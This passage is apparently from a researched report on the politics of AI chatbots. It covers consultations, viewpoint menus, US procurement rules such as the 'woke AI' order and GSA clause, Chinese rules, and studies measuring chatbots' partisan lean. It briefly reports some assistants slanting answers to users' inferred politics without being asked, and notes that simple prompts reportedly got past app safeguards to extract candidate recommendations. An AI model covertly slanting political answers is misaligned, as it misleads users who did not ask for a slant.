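It is also unclear which public a company should ask. Anthropic sampled Americans and OpenAI required participants to read English, but people all over the world use both companies' chatbots. Even a national sample can look unrepresentative to the people it is meant to represent. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) found that political alignment had more effect than demographic traits on whether people felt represented. Anthropic balanced its sample by demographic traits but not by politics. Several teams that OpenAI funded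 also found that public opinion changed often, "even day-to-day", according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*.

Newer projects deal with some of these problems. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* draws on seven rounds of discussion with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. A forum at Stanford on the behaviour of AI agents gave briefing materials, which outside experts had checked for balance, to representative samples of Americans and Indians. Repeated rounds can track how opinions change, and briefings can make them better informed, but neither can determine whether a chatbot in Denmark should follow the Danish public, the European public or everyone who uses it.

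### Letting users choose

If no public has a good claim to decide for everyone, a company could let each user choose from a menu of viewpoints, such as conservative, socialist, libertarian and balanced. Elon Musk's opinions would then reach only the people who selected them, and a Catholic family could have a Catholic AI tutor without imposing it on anyone else.

OpenAI already offers custom personalities, and it has suggested that future work could define "multiple defaults, each reflecting different perspectives and value systems". xAI says it aims to "maximize" users' control, according to the Oversight Board. Letting users choose from visible options is different from having a chatbot infer their preferences. In Timoneda's experiment, some assistants adapted their answers to scripted users who had only mentioned their politics, even on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The scripted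 users had not asked for a slant, and real users might not notice one.

The main objection to a menu of viewpoints is that people will choose whatever confirms their beliefs. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which searching with a language model led people towards one-sided information and more polarised opinions, even when the model was meant to be neutral. A menu could strengthen that tendency. Companies that train on users' reactions might then push the viewpoints further apart. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) supports this with a simulation and an analysis of a common training method, but it includes no observations of how commercial chatbots have changed.

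Other evidence suggests that chatbots can be good at presenting opposing views. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots with varied personas, cites a finding that people resist such views less when they come from a chatbot, because they consider it less biased than a human. In the experiment behind *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants talked with a chatbot from their political side or the other side, which either agreed or disagreed with them. Polarisation fell when the chatbot responded in a way people didn't expect from its side. A conservative chatbot that sometimes disagreed with conservatives might therefore do some good, but few people would pick it from a menu for that reason.

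This evidence is indirect because the researchers assigned the chatbots in that experiment, whereas a menu would let people choose. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* calls the effect of differing personas "understudied". The objection is plausible enough to justify some limits. A company could let the chosen viewpoint affect emphasis and examples but not facts, and have the chatbot include the best opposing argument. Users who wanted only agreement would find these limits annoying, and some would switch to a product without them.

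### What each approach leaves to the company

Under human rights law, the company still decides nearly everything a chatbot volunteers about domestic politics. It also decides how much to reveal about government pressure, unless a law or an outside body compels it to disclose more.

Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to choose the participants, the prompts and the cut-off for public input before the public has authorised anyone to do so. In the two companies' exercises, staff or their research partners made those choices. Beltoft and colleagues also distinguish consulting citizens from letting them make decisions that bind the organiser. OpenAI's exercise was a consultation, and the company said it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking rules. Even a binding public constitution would depend on the company to train the model faithfully.

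Even when users can choose a chatbot's viewpoint, the company decides which viewpoints to offer and what "conservative" means. Truth Search's left-leaning answers show how inaccurate such a label can be. The company also sets the default for everyone who never opens the settings, and OpenAI calls defaults "powerful". An owner who wanted to influence voters could offer every viewpoint and slant only the default.

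## The view that government should require neutrality

Companies can choose whether to adopt human rights standards, public consultations or menus of viewpoints. A government can instead require companies to meet a neutrality standard, or refuse to buy chatbots that fail it. The Trump administration has mostly taken the second approach.

Supporters of this policy start from the government's role as a customer. Federal employees use language models to summarise documents and draft letters, and taxpayers of every party pay for them. If a vendor has trained a model to favour one side, the vendor's opinions enter work that officials do in the public's name. President Trump's executive order of July 23, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), lists examples of what he wants agencies to avoid. They include a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope and the Founding Fathers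 in its pictures, and another that generated an answer saying a user should not "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

Supporters also object that a handful of unelected executives set the political terms on which millions of people get information. They see an elected government as one of the few institutions strong enough to bargain with those executives. The order is more modest. Under it, the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in ...", but conditions on federal purchases can still affect the public. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objects to rules that would force vendors to maintain a separate government version. To avoid that expense, a company may change the model everyone uses.

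### The executive order and its exception

The order directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

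The exception plainly covers requests for one-sided text. If an economist at the Labor Department asks for the best case against raising the minimum wage, the model may write it. The exception also covers judgments that are "readily accessible" to users. If Gab offered its conservative chatbot, Arya, to an agency and published the instructions that make it conservative, Gab could argue that users can readily see Arya's judgments and that Arya therefore complies. The maker of an openly socialist chatbot could argue the same. The order gives this argument some support, because it tells the White House budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

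An official could still reject Arya. The exception applies to the ban on building in judgments, but it may not apply to the separate requirement that models be neutral and nonpartisan. Arya would also have to answer factual questions truthfully, however openly it was labeled.

The word "intentionally" also limits the order. A developer whose model leans left only because of its training data has not intentionally encoded a slant. The order is better suited to catching a slant that somebody chose and hid, such as an owner's secret instruction.

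### What a vendor must hand over

That December, the budget office's director issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo known as M-26-04 that tells agencies how to apply the order. It requires them to write the two principles into every new contract for a language model. Where practicable, agencies should also amend existing contracts before they extend them.

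Every vendor must supply the developer's acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model's training and testing, guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests. The memo's example of such a test is paired political prompts, the method Anthropic uses. Agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour.

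An agency can also ask whether a developer changed a model to satisfy any government other than the US federal government. That would reveal changes made for the Chinese government or the state of California, but not those made for the federal government. The Oversight Board's proposal for disclosing government pressure would cover federal pressure too.

If a vendor breaks the principles and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can terminate the contract for default. Under the order, the vendor then pays for removing the system. M-26-04 exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

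The memo mainly requires information and does not ban any particular model, according to Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Hickok (2026) criticises it in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a weakness because a company can choose a test on which its own model does well. But the memo at least lets agencies ask for the method as well as the score, which gives them a chance to notice a favourable choice of test.

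### The contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, then tried to turn the principles into a standard contract clause. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the order in one respect, because it banned intentional partisan judgments without the exception for those the user requests or can see. Honestly labeling Arya would therefore not have made it compliant.

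The March draft also prohibited an AI system from refusing a request because of the company's "discretionary policies". An agency could then have demanded any lawful output that a company's usage policy forbids, including output unrelated to political balance.

GSA published a new draft in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that the draft dropped the ban on refusals and the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. But it tightened the duty of neutrality by requiring contractors to "ensure" that a model complied, where the March draft had required only commercial efforts. It would also let the government run its own tests without warning and keep the methods secret unless it used the results against a vendor.

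The Business Software Alliance objected in July that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" were too vague for engineers to implement. It also argued that nobody can guarantee factual accuracy, because language models produce their answers by probability. Many contractors resell models that they did not develop and cannot retrain. Under the draft, such a contractor could fail a test it had never seen and then have to pay for the model's removal.

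Several of the association's points are sound, although it represents companies that want to avoid these risks. The argument from probability is a good objection to requiring perfection, but not to requiring that a model stay below a stated rate of biased answers, which OpenAI and Anthropic already try to measure. Secret tests also have a legitimate purpose, since published questions are easier to game. GSA could publish its definition of bias and its scoring rules and keep only the questions secret, so that vendors would know the standard but could not rehearse the answers.

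GSA conceded much of this in the final clause. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. GSA removed the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and capped a contractor's liability for removal costs at 25% of the value of the affected order. A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, though GSA still has to complete a formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

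The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend a model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant, and worried that officials could declare some content ideological and refuse to work with a company on that basis. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the pared-back clause was less open to political abuse than the drafts, but still left officials some room to "force the hand of a vendor".

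The Pentagon issued its own guidance on October 20. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a memo in which John Tenaglia, a senior contracting official, told the armed services that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. He attached templates for deciding what information to request, telling bidders what documents to submit, and writing the principles into contracts. Each part of the department may adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks. That flexibility makes sense, since a tool that summarises security incidents raises fewer political questions than a public chatbot, but it could lead two offices to hold the same model to different standards.

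### Whether naming "DEI" makes the standard partisan

The order's definition of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex and discriminating on either basis, which people of any party could call defects in a chatbot. But it also includes "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Americans disagree about these concepts largely along party lines, and the order gives no example of a dogma that is popular on the right.

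If a Democratic president ordered agencies to avoid models that favour "ideological dogmas such as Christian nationalism", Republicans would reasonably suspect that officials would look harder for right-wing bias than for left-wing bias. The words "such as" would let officials object to other dogmas, but vendors would know which one the president cared about. Trump left little doubt about his priorities when he signed his own order, saying "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025).

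Naming DEI can also bring the two principles into conflict. Suppose an official asks what research has found about unconscious bias in hiring. A truthful answer would describe the studies and the disputes over them. But a vendor worried about breaking the rule might train the model to avoid the concept, so a rule meant to promote accuracy would give the official a worse answer.

The order's wording is therefore partisan, though a neutrality requirement need not be. Vought restated the principles in M-26-04 without mentioning DEI, and GSA eventually removed its mention of DEI too. These changes make the written rules fairer, but the original order is still in force, and officials who answer to the president still decide which content counts as ideological.

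### Buying, investigating and pressuring

A government that declines to buy a chatbot does not censor it, because the company can still sell it to everyone else. An agency that puts a chatbot on its own website also has a good claim to decide how it answers visitors. Justice Kagan's warning in the Moody case, that government should not "un-bias" private speech, applies less directly to speech that government pays for.

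American law limits what the government can demand in return for its money. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal funds to fight AIDS abroad must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court objected that the rule regulated what the groups said outside the programme Congress was funding. By the same reasoning, an agency has a stronger legal case for setting terms for the copy of a model its staff use than for the model the public uses. A vendor may be able to keep the two separate by giving the government a different system prompt. They are harder to separate if compliance requires retraining a model that all customers share.

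The Court has also held, in Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr (1996), that a government generally may not end a contract to punish a contractor for speaking on public matters. A neutral purchasing rule can become unlawful if officials apply it only to companies that criticise them, though a company would have to prove that officials meant to punish it for the criticism.

In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after a conservative website asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism and several put Trump last. Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers and demanded internal records about how they shape their chatbots' answers. He also said they could lose Section 230 protection. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot, Copilot, had reportedly declined to rank the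 presidents.

Bailey's best argument is that a company misleads customers if it advertises an objective product and secretly slants it. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and one unflattering ranking is poor evidence of a hidden slant. An investigation can also discourage speech before any court rules, because a company can change its chatbot to avoid the cost of answering. In May 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a comparable demand for records, which Texas attorney general Ken Paxton had sent to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog. The court thought the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

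Officials can also apply pressure without a formal demand. In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Such pressure is hard to prove when a company complies quietly, because outsiders see only that its policy has changed. Politicians of both parties have been accused of this. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies for records of any Biden administration attempts to make them censor lawful speech in AI products. A company that hopes for federal contracts now has a similar reason to anticipate what the Trump administration wants. The timing of Anthropic's even-handedness test is consistent with that motive but does not prove it.

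### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began when Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused to accept restrictions. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026) that Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company and at one point ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Here, "woke" described the company's refusal to permit certain uses of Claude, not a slant in the chatbot's answers.

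The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded Claude under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). That law did not require the Pentagon to show that Claude had violated either of the executive order's principles.

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Anthropic's exclusion 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

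This argument resembles Kreuder's objection to xAI's power over Grok, and an unexpected change to a model is more dangerous for an army than for a person checking a claim on X. But any company that hosts or updates its own model could make such a change, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. The government can answer that officials had more reason to worry about Anthropic because it had already opposed some military uses. Even so, more neutral answers would not remove the risk, so an official who disliked a company's politics could use the argument against it whatever its chatbot said. The Pentagon could reduce the risk more directly by requiring notice of changes or by running a fixed copy that the developer cannot alter.

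On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says the secretary denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. By late November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

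### State-set values in Chinese law

China regulates chatbots offered to the public, whether or not the state buys them. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party lists 12 of these, including prosperity, democracy, freedom, patriotism and harmony. Most of these values are broad and uncontroversial, but the same article specifically prohibits content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, damages the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

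A technical standard of February 2024 required providers to compile at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, the second set covering subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of a sample from the second. To pass, a model therefore had to give acceptable answers about the political system rather than avoid politics altogether.

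American purchasing rules are much narrower than China's. A vendor that fails them loses federal business but keeps its other customers, and it can challenge the government in court, as Anthropic did with some success in California. But both countries' rules share the weakness of letting officials interpret broad political terms. "Unsolicited ideological content" could come to mean whatever the current administration dislikes, just as Chinese officials decide what damages the country's image.

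Under China's measures, providers must also make generated content more accurate. A provider can't fully comply when a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, because an accurate answer would describe the army killing protesters, which the censors don't allow.

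## Do chatbots lean the way their makers do?

China's rules give its AI companies a legal reason to build the state's politics into their models, so any effect of makers' politics on chatbots should be easiest to see by comparing Chinese models with American ones. It should be harder to find within the United States, because no law prescribes a company's politics, and the training text, staff and customers influence a chatbot as well as the owner's opinions. Researchers have found clear differences between countries. Among the large American companies, they have found one notable exception, Grok, and much contradictory evidence about how strong any slant is.

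### Differences between countries

Buyl and colleagues made one of the widest comparisons in 2024. They took 3,991 politically important people from a database built on Wikipedia and asked 19 models to describe each one, with requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They avoided asking for opinions because the answers change with the wording of the question and even with the order of the options. Nothing in the requests suggested that anyone was studying the model's politics. They then pasted each description into a new conversation with the same model and asked what the description's writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. In the published example, Claude rated its own description of Snowden as neutral. The researchers tested each model in whichever of six languages it supported: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish.

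They also tagged each person with causes such as equality or nationalisation, using 61 tags in all, and averaged the ratings for each tag. A model that wrote warmly about environmentalists and coldly about nationalists would get a political profile without answering a political question. The main difference between the profiles, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation, ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Google's Gemini was near the progressive end. Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, were at the other extreme.

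The gap was especially clear when the researchers compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The people whom the American models described much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those whom the Chinese models described more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The researchers also found significant differences among the American models over progressive values, along the lines that people already suspected.

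The paper's title, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, is stronger than its evidence. The same model gave different assessments in different languages, and Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen one set of politics for French speakers and another for Arabic speakers. More likely, the model learned from different writers in each language. If a Chinese company trains a model on a lot of Chinese text, the model will pick up the attitudes in that text, including the effects of decades of censorship, even if nobody at the company thinks about Hong Kong. A company that deliberately trained its model to praise Chinese leaders could produce the same descriptions. Only the company's records, or a change that outsiders can trace, would show whether the slant was deliberate.

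Another weakness is that each model graded its own work in the second stage. If one model calls a mildly admiring text "neutral" and another calls it "positive", some of the difference between their scores comes from the grading. The researchers subtracted each group's average rating before comparing regions, which removes a general tendency to grade generously but not a tendency to grade one side more generously.

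### Political quizzes

In autumn 2025, Brookings researchers gave two political quizzes to ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini, Grok, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements and places people on an economic scale and a social one. The Pew Research Center's quiz has 16 questions and assigns people to groups that range from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers asked each question three times in fresh conversations and used the most common answer. When a chatbot declined to answer, they told it up to five times to choose one of the options.

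Brookings took its wording from a 2024 test by the researcher David Rozado so that it could look for changes since then. Only Grok had moved noticeably to the right. The other mainstream chatbots still leaned left, with no sign that Donald Trump's return to office had changed them. Brookings found no meaningful shift to the right in Meta's Llama, even though Meta had loosened its rules for Facebook and complained that AI models leaned left.

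Grok's results were mixed. Its answers to the Political Compass Test had shifted to the right, but the Pew quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal", on the left of the scale. xAI may have changed how Grok handles some subjects but not others, and a 16-question quiz could easily miss those changes.

Two companies with openly conservative politics tried to offer a conservative alternative to other chatbots, and on these quizzes one of them, Arya's maker, more or less succeeded. Arya was the most conservative chatbot on both quizzes. Asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both 50 or declined. But its three answers to the same question differed 42.5% of the time, and it sometimes scrambled "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly". The other company's chatbot, Truth Search, came out as "outsider left" on the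 Pew quiz.

### Arguments in thirty words

In June 2026, The Washington Post tested Arya and the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok with questions that researchers had designed about contentious issues. The Post sent the questions through APIs and limited every answer to 30 words, according to AInauten's news digest *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* The Post then recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

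OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The Post's article, reprinted in Jewish World Review as *AI politically biased*, reports that it gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43.3% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the exception, presented both sides in 93% of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok and Arya leaned left more often than right.

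The word limit probably accounts for much of the one-sidedness, since thirty words leave little room to argue both sides of an issue like abortion. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun of the test on Claude. With the Post's settings, Claude gave only left-leaning arguments 38.0% of the time, close to the Post's figure. The share fell to 16.7% without the word limit and to 9.3% without any of the test's system prompt. It fell to zero after the author also excluded questions he considered fringe.

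The last step deserves less weight than the others, because deciding which questions are fringe is a political judgement. The first two steps, which do not depend on that judgement, eliminate about three-quarters of the effect. Even so, the Post's result is some evidence of the direction of the lean. If the questions were balanced, a model with no lean and room for only one argument should drop the left-leaning argument about as often as the right-leaning one, but GPT-5.5 almost always dropped the right-leaning one. In the rerun, ChatGPT still leaned slightly left under more realistic conditions.

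### Swedish essays and opinion pieces

In the Swedish study, Bruinsma and colleagues asked the models for the kinds of text people actually request, rather than using quizzes or short answers. They wrote three versions of each request (neutral, favourable and hostile), for a total of 148,302 requests across the six models. They compared the models' politics using only the neutral version.

Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral treated the 107 proposals in much the same way. Their scores had average correlations of 0.79 to 0.82 with those of the other models, where 1 would mean that two models' scores rose and fell exactly together. GPT's average was 0.77, and Grok's was only 0.63.

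Grok differed in a consistent direction, as the average grades show (−2 is entirely against a proposal and +2 entirely for it).

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Make people with dual citizenship eligible for deportation | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Deport foreign nationals immediately even for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |
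| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Make children eligible for prison sentences | +1.40 | +0.63 |

The other five models also scored above zero on deportation, burqas and prison for children, which would be odd if they simply leaned left. They did so because a request to write about why something should happen invites a text in favour of it, and all the models tend to write one. A single score is therefore weak evidence of a model's politics. The differences between models are more useful because every model received the same requests.

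The two proposals on gender are the best evidence that Grok leans to the right of the others. Its texts were more favourable than theirs to repealing the existing reform and more opposed to extending it, which is the conservative direction in both cases. If Grok were merely more agreeable, it would have supported both proposals more strongly. Its texts did not all take the conservative side, however. On the third gender, 12 argued mostly or only in favour, 25 were balanced, 37 argued against and three were refusals.

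The researchers also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the proposals. All six models came out numerically closest to the Social Democrats, with Grok almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The differences are also weak evidence of a political leaning because a model that wrote only balanced texts would score zero on everything and come out closest to whichever party had the fewest strong opinions. Chalmers University of Technology announced that five of the six chatbots stay in the political middle ground, but part of that result may come from averaging texts that argue for different sides.

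### Candidates in 479 American races

Convovo, a research team that worked with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governor. It ran the test on October 21, 2026, less than two weeks before the US midterm elections, using the companies' APIs with web search turned on. The team named the race but not the candidates, and told the model to pick one person without hedging. It asked about each race three times, so each model gave 1,437 answers.

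When they named a candidate from one of the two main parties, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. Both models often refused to name a candidate despite the instruction, and the percentages exclude those refusals. The counts behind them come from Convovo's public data, as the Taiwanese outlet 媒角抵加News reported in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026).

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
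|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other or unclear | 13 | 24 |

GPT recommended a Democrat in 75% of all its answers, while Grok recommended a Republican in 66% of its answers. The two models agreed in fewer than one race in ten, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

These percentages measure which way a model leans, not how far. Suppose a model slightly preferred the Democrat in nearly every race, perhaps because it gave a little more weight to health care than to taxes. Forced to choose, it would pick the Democrat in nearly all of them, just as a model that strongly opposed Republicans would. Candidates of the same party also tend to hold the same positions, so the 479 races are closer to one question asked many times than to 479 independent questions.

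The team then turned search off, and Grok almost stopped answering. In one version of this test, where the question also listed the candidates and their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. A smaller test on 30 races hints at which way each model leans without the web. GPT chose the Democrat 24 times and a Republican once, and refused five times. Grok chose the Democrat three times and refused 27 times.

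Parikh concluded that GPT's choice is largely fixed in its weights, whereas Grok's depends mainly on what it searches for and finds. The refusals are consistent with this. But the larger test changed both the access to search and the list of names, so it can't isolate the effect of search. Three answers are also far too few to show that Grok would prefer Democrats without the web.

Grok and GPT differed in their sources as well as their recommendations. Begeek reports that Grok cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and X in 41%. It also used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Grok searched more often for the candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime, while GPT searched more often for their positions on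 health care and abortion. GPT sometimes searched for more information only about the Democrat. Grok more often compared the two candidates, and it was more likely to recommend the Democrat when the Republican was involved in a major controversy.

A company can still be responsible for a slant that comes from its chatbot's searches. Grok wrote its own search terms, as xAI had trained it to do. It also drew heavily on X, which Musk controls, so X's users could influence its recommendations without anyone telling it to favour Republicans. GPT relied on outlets that have content partnerships with OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026).

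Convovo also found that every request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens (word fragments) that the researchers had not written and could not read or remove. These tokens could be political instructions or ordinary directions for using the search tool.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is designed to be objective by default and that the test does not reflect how people normally use it. The second claim is largely right. The ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused the same question, and the Algorithms+Elections Project found that ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate outright in people's own accounts. But Parikh says that simple prompts got past the apps' safeguards and produced recommendations much like those from the API. Other companies also build products on the API, and their users may not be covered by the safeguards that OpenAI put in its own app.

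### Why the tests disagree

Grok's results show how much a verdict can depend on the test.

| Test | Task | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Free Systems, models out by late summer 2025 | Answer contentious questions, with Americans as judges | Most left-wing of the major models |
| Brookings, autumn 2025 | Political Compass Test | Further right than in an earlier test |
| Brookings, autumn 2025 | Pew quiz | "Establishment liberal" |
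| Forum AI, May 2026 | Answer questions about the news | Biased answers mostly leaned right |
| Washington Post, June 2026 | Answer in 30 words | Left more often than right |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, July–August 2026 | Write essays, speeches and posts in Swedish | More conservative than the other five on migration, crime and gender |
| Convovo, October 2026 | Name a candidate, with web search | Republican in 92% of major-party choices |

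Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Forum AI and the Post reached opposite conclusions about Grok within weeks of each other.

Some of the disagreement reflects real changes to Grok, because xAI released several versions in this period and altered it in other ways too. Answers can also drift without a new release, so a test goes out of date quite quickly. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the traits chatbots associated with particular candidates shifted during the 2024 campaign.

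The task matters at least as much. A quiz or a demand for one name makes the model choose, while an open request lets it discuss several views. The clearest example is OpenAI's GPT, which was the most one-sided model in the Post's test but the most balanced in the Swedish one, where most of its texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals. The two tests used different versions of GPT and different languages, but the most likely explanation is that GPT usually gives both sides when it has room and only the left-leaning one when it doesn't.

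This makes open tests a better guide to what users normally read, while forced choices better indicate what the model would produce if its safeguards failed. Someone who asks ChatGPT to explain a Senate race will probably get a fairly balanced answer. Forced-choice results matter more for a voter who insists that the chatbot name a candidate, or for a developer who builds a voting guide on the API and tells the model to be brief and decisive.

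Search can change the result even when the subject stays the same. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models an open question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days before the midterms, leaving the models to decide what a voter needed to know. The news outlet Grok cited most was the New York Times, which is surprising given Convovo's list of its sources. Both findings can be true, since the voter guide and social media platform on that list are not news outlets. But they suggest that Grok may use different sources when someone asks about a race than when someone demands a recommendation. GPT took about a quarter of its citations from government websites and almost a fifth from the candidates' own sites. Most pairs of models shared fewer than a tenth of their sources.

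The studies also differ in who decides what counts as left or right. Brookings left that to the people who wrote the quizzes, and Free Systems to a sample of Americans. In the Swedish study, a Google model graded texts from six models, one of which was also Google's. The Algorithms+Elections Project took more precautions, using one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI as judges and not telling them whether ChatGPT had used its memory of the user. That protects against favouritism towards one company, but not against a slant that both judges share.

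Judging a chatbot's political lean also requires a midpoint, which varies by country. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American study every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, while in Sweden no party was clearly closest. Defending publicly funded health care is partisan in the United States but largely uncontroversial in Sweden. The difference in results may therefore come more from the countries' politics than from the models.

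### The case for shared training

Most chatbots tend to lean the same way, whoever owns them. This suggests that the main cause is the text and methods that all companies use, rather than owners' politics, which would make chatbots with very different owners lean in different directions.

DeepSeek is a good test because its Chinese maker has no obvious stake in American party politics. Yet The Decoder lists it with OpenAI as having the strongest left-leaning bias in the Post's test, and in Sweden it handled the proposals much as Claude and Gemini did. DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss Tiananmen, so Chinese law clearly affects what they write about China, but it apparently doesn't stop them from picking up common English-language opinions about American disputes.

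Conservative owners have also struggled to get conservative chatbots. Arya leaned right on Brookings' quizzes but left in the Post's test. Truth Search leaned left even though almost all the outlets it cited were conservative. The owners' wishes don't easily explain these results. An easier explanation is that the models had already learned a political lean before the owners began to adjust them. Brookings attributes the chatbots' common lean to training text that draws heavily on Reddit and Wikipedia.

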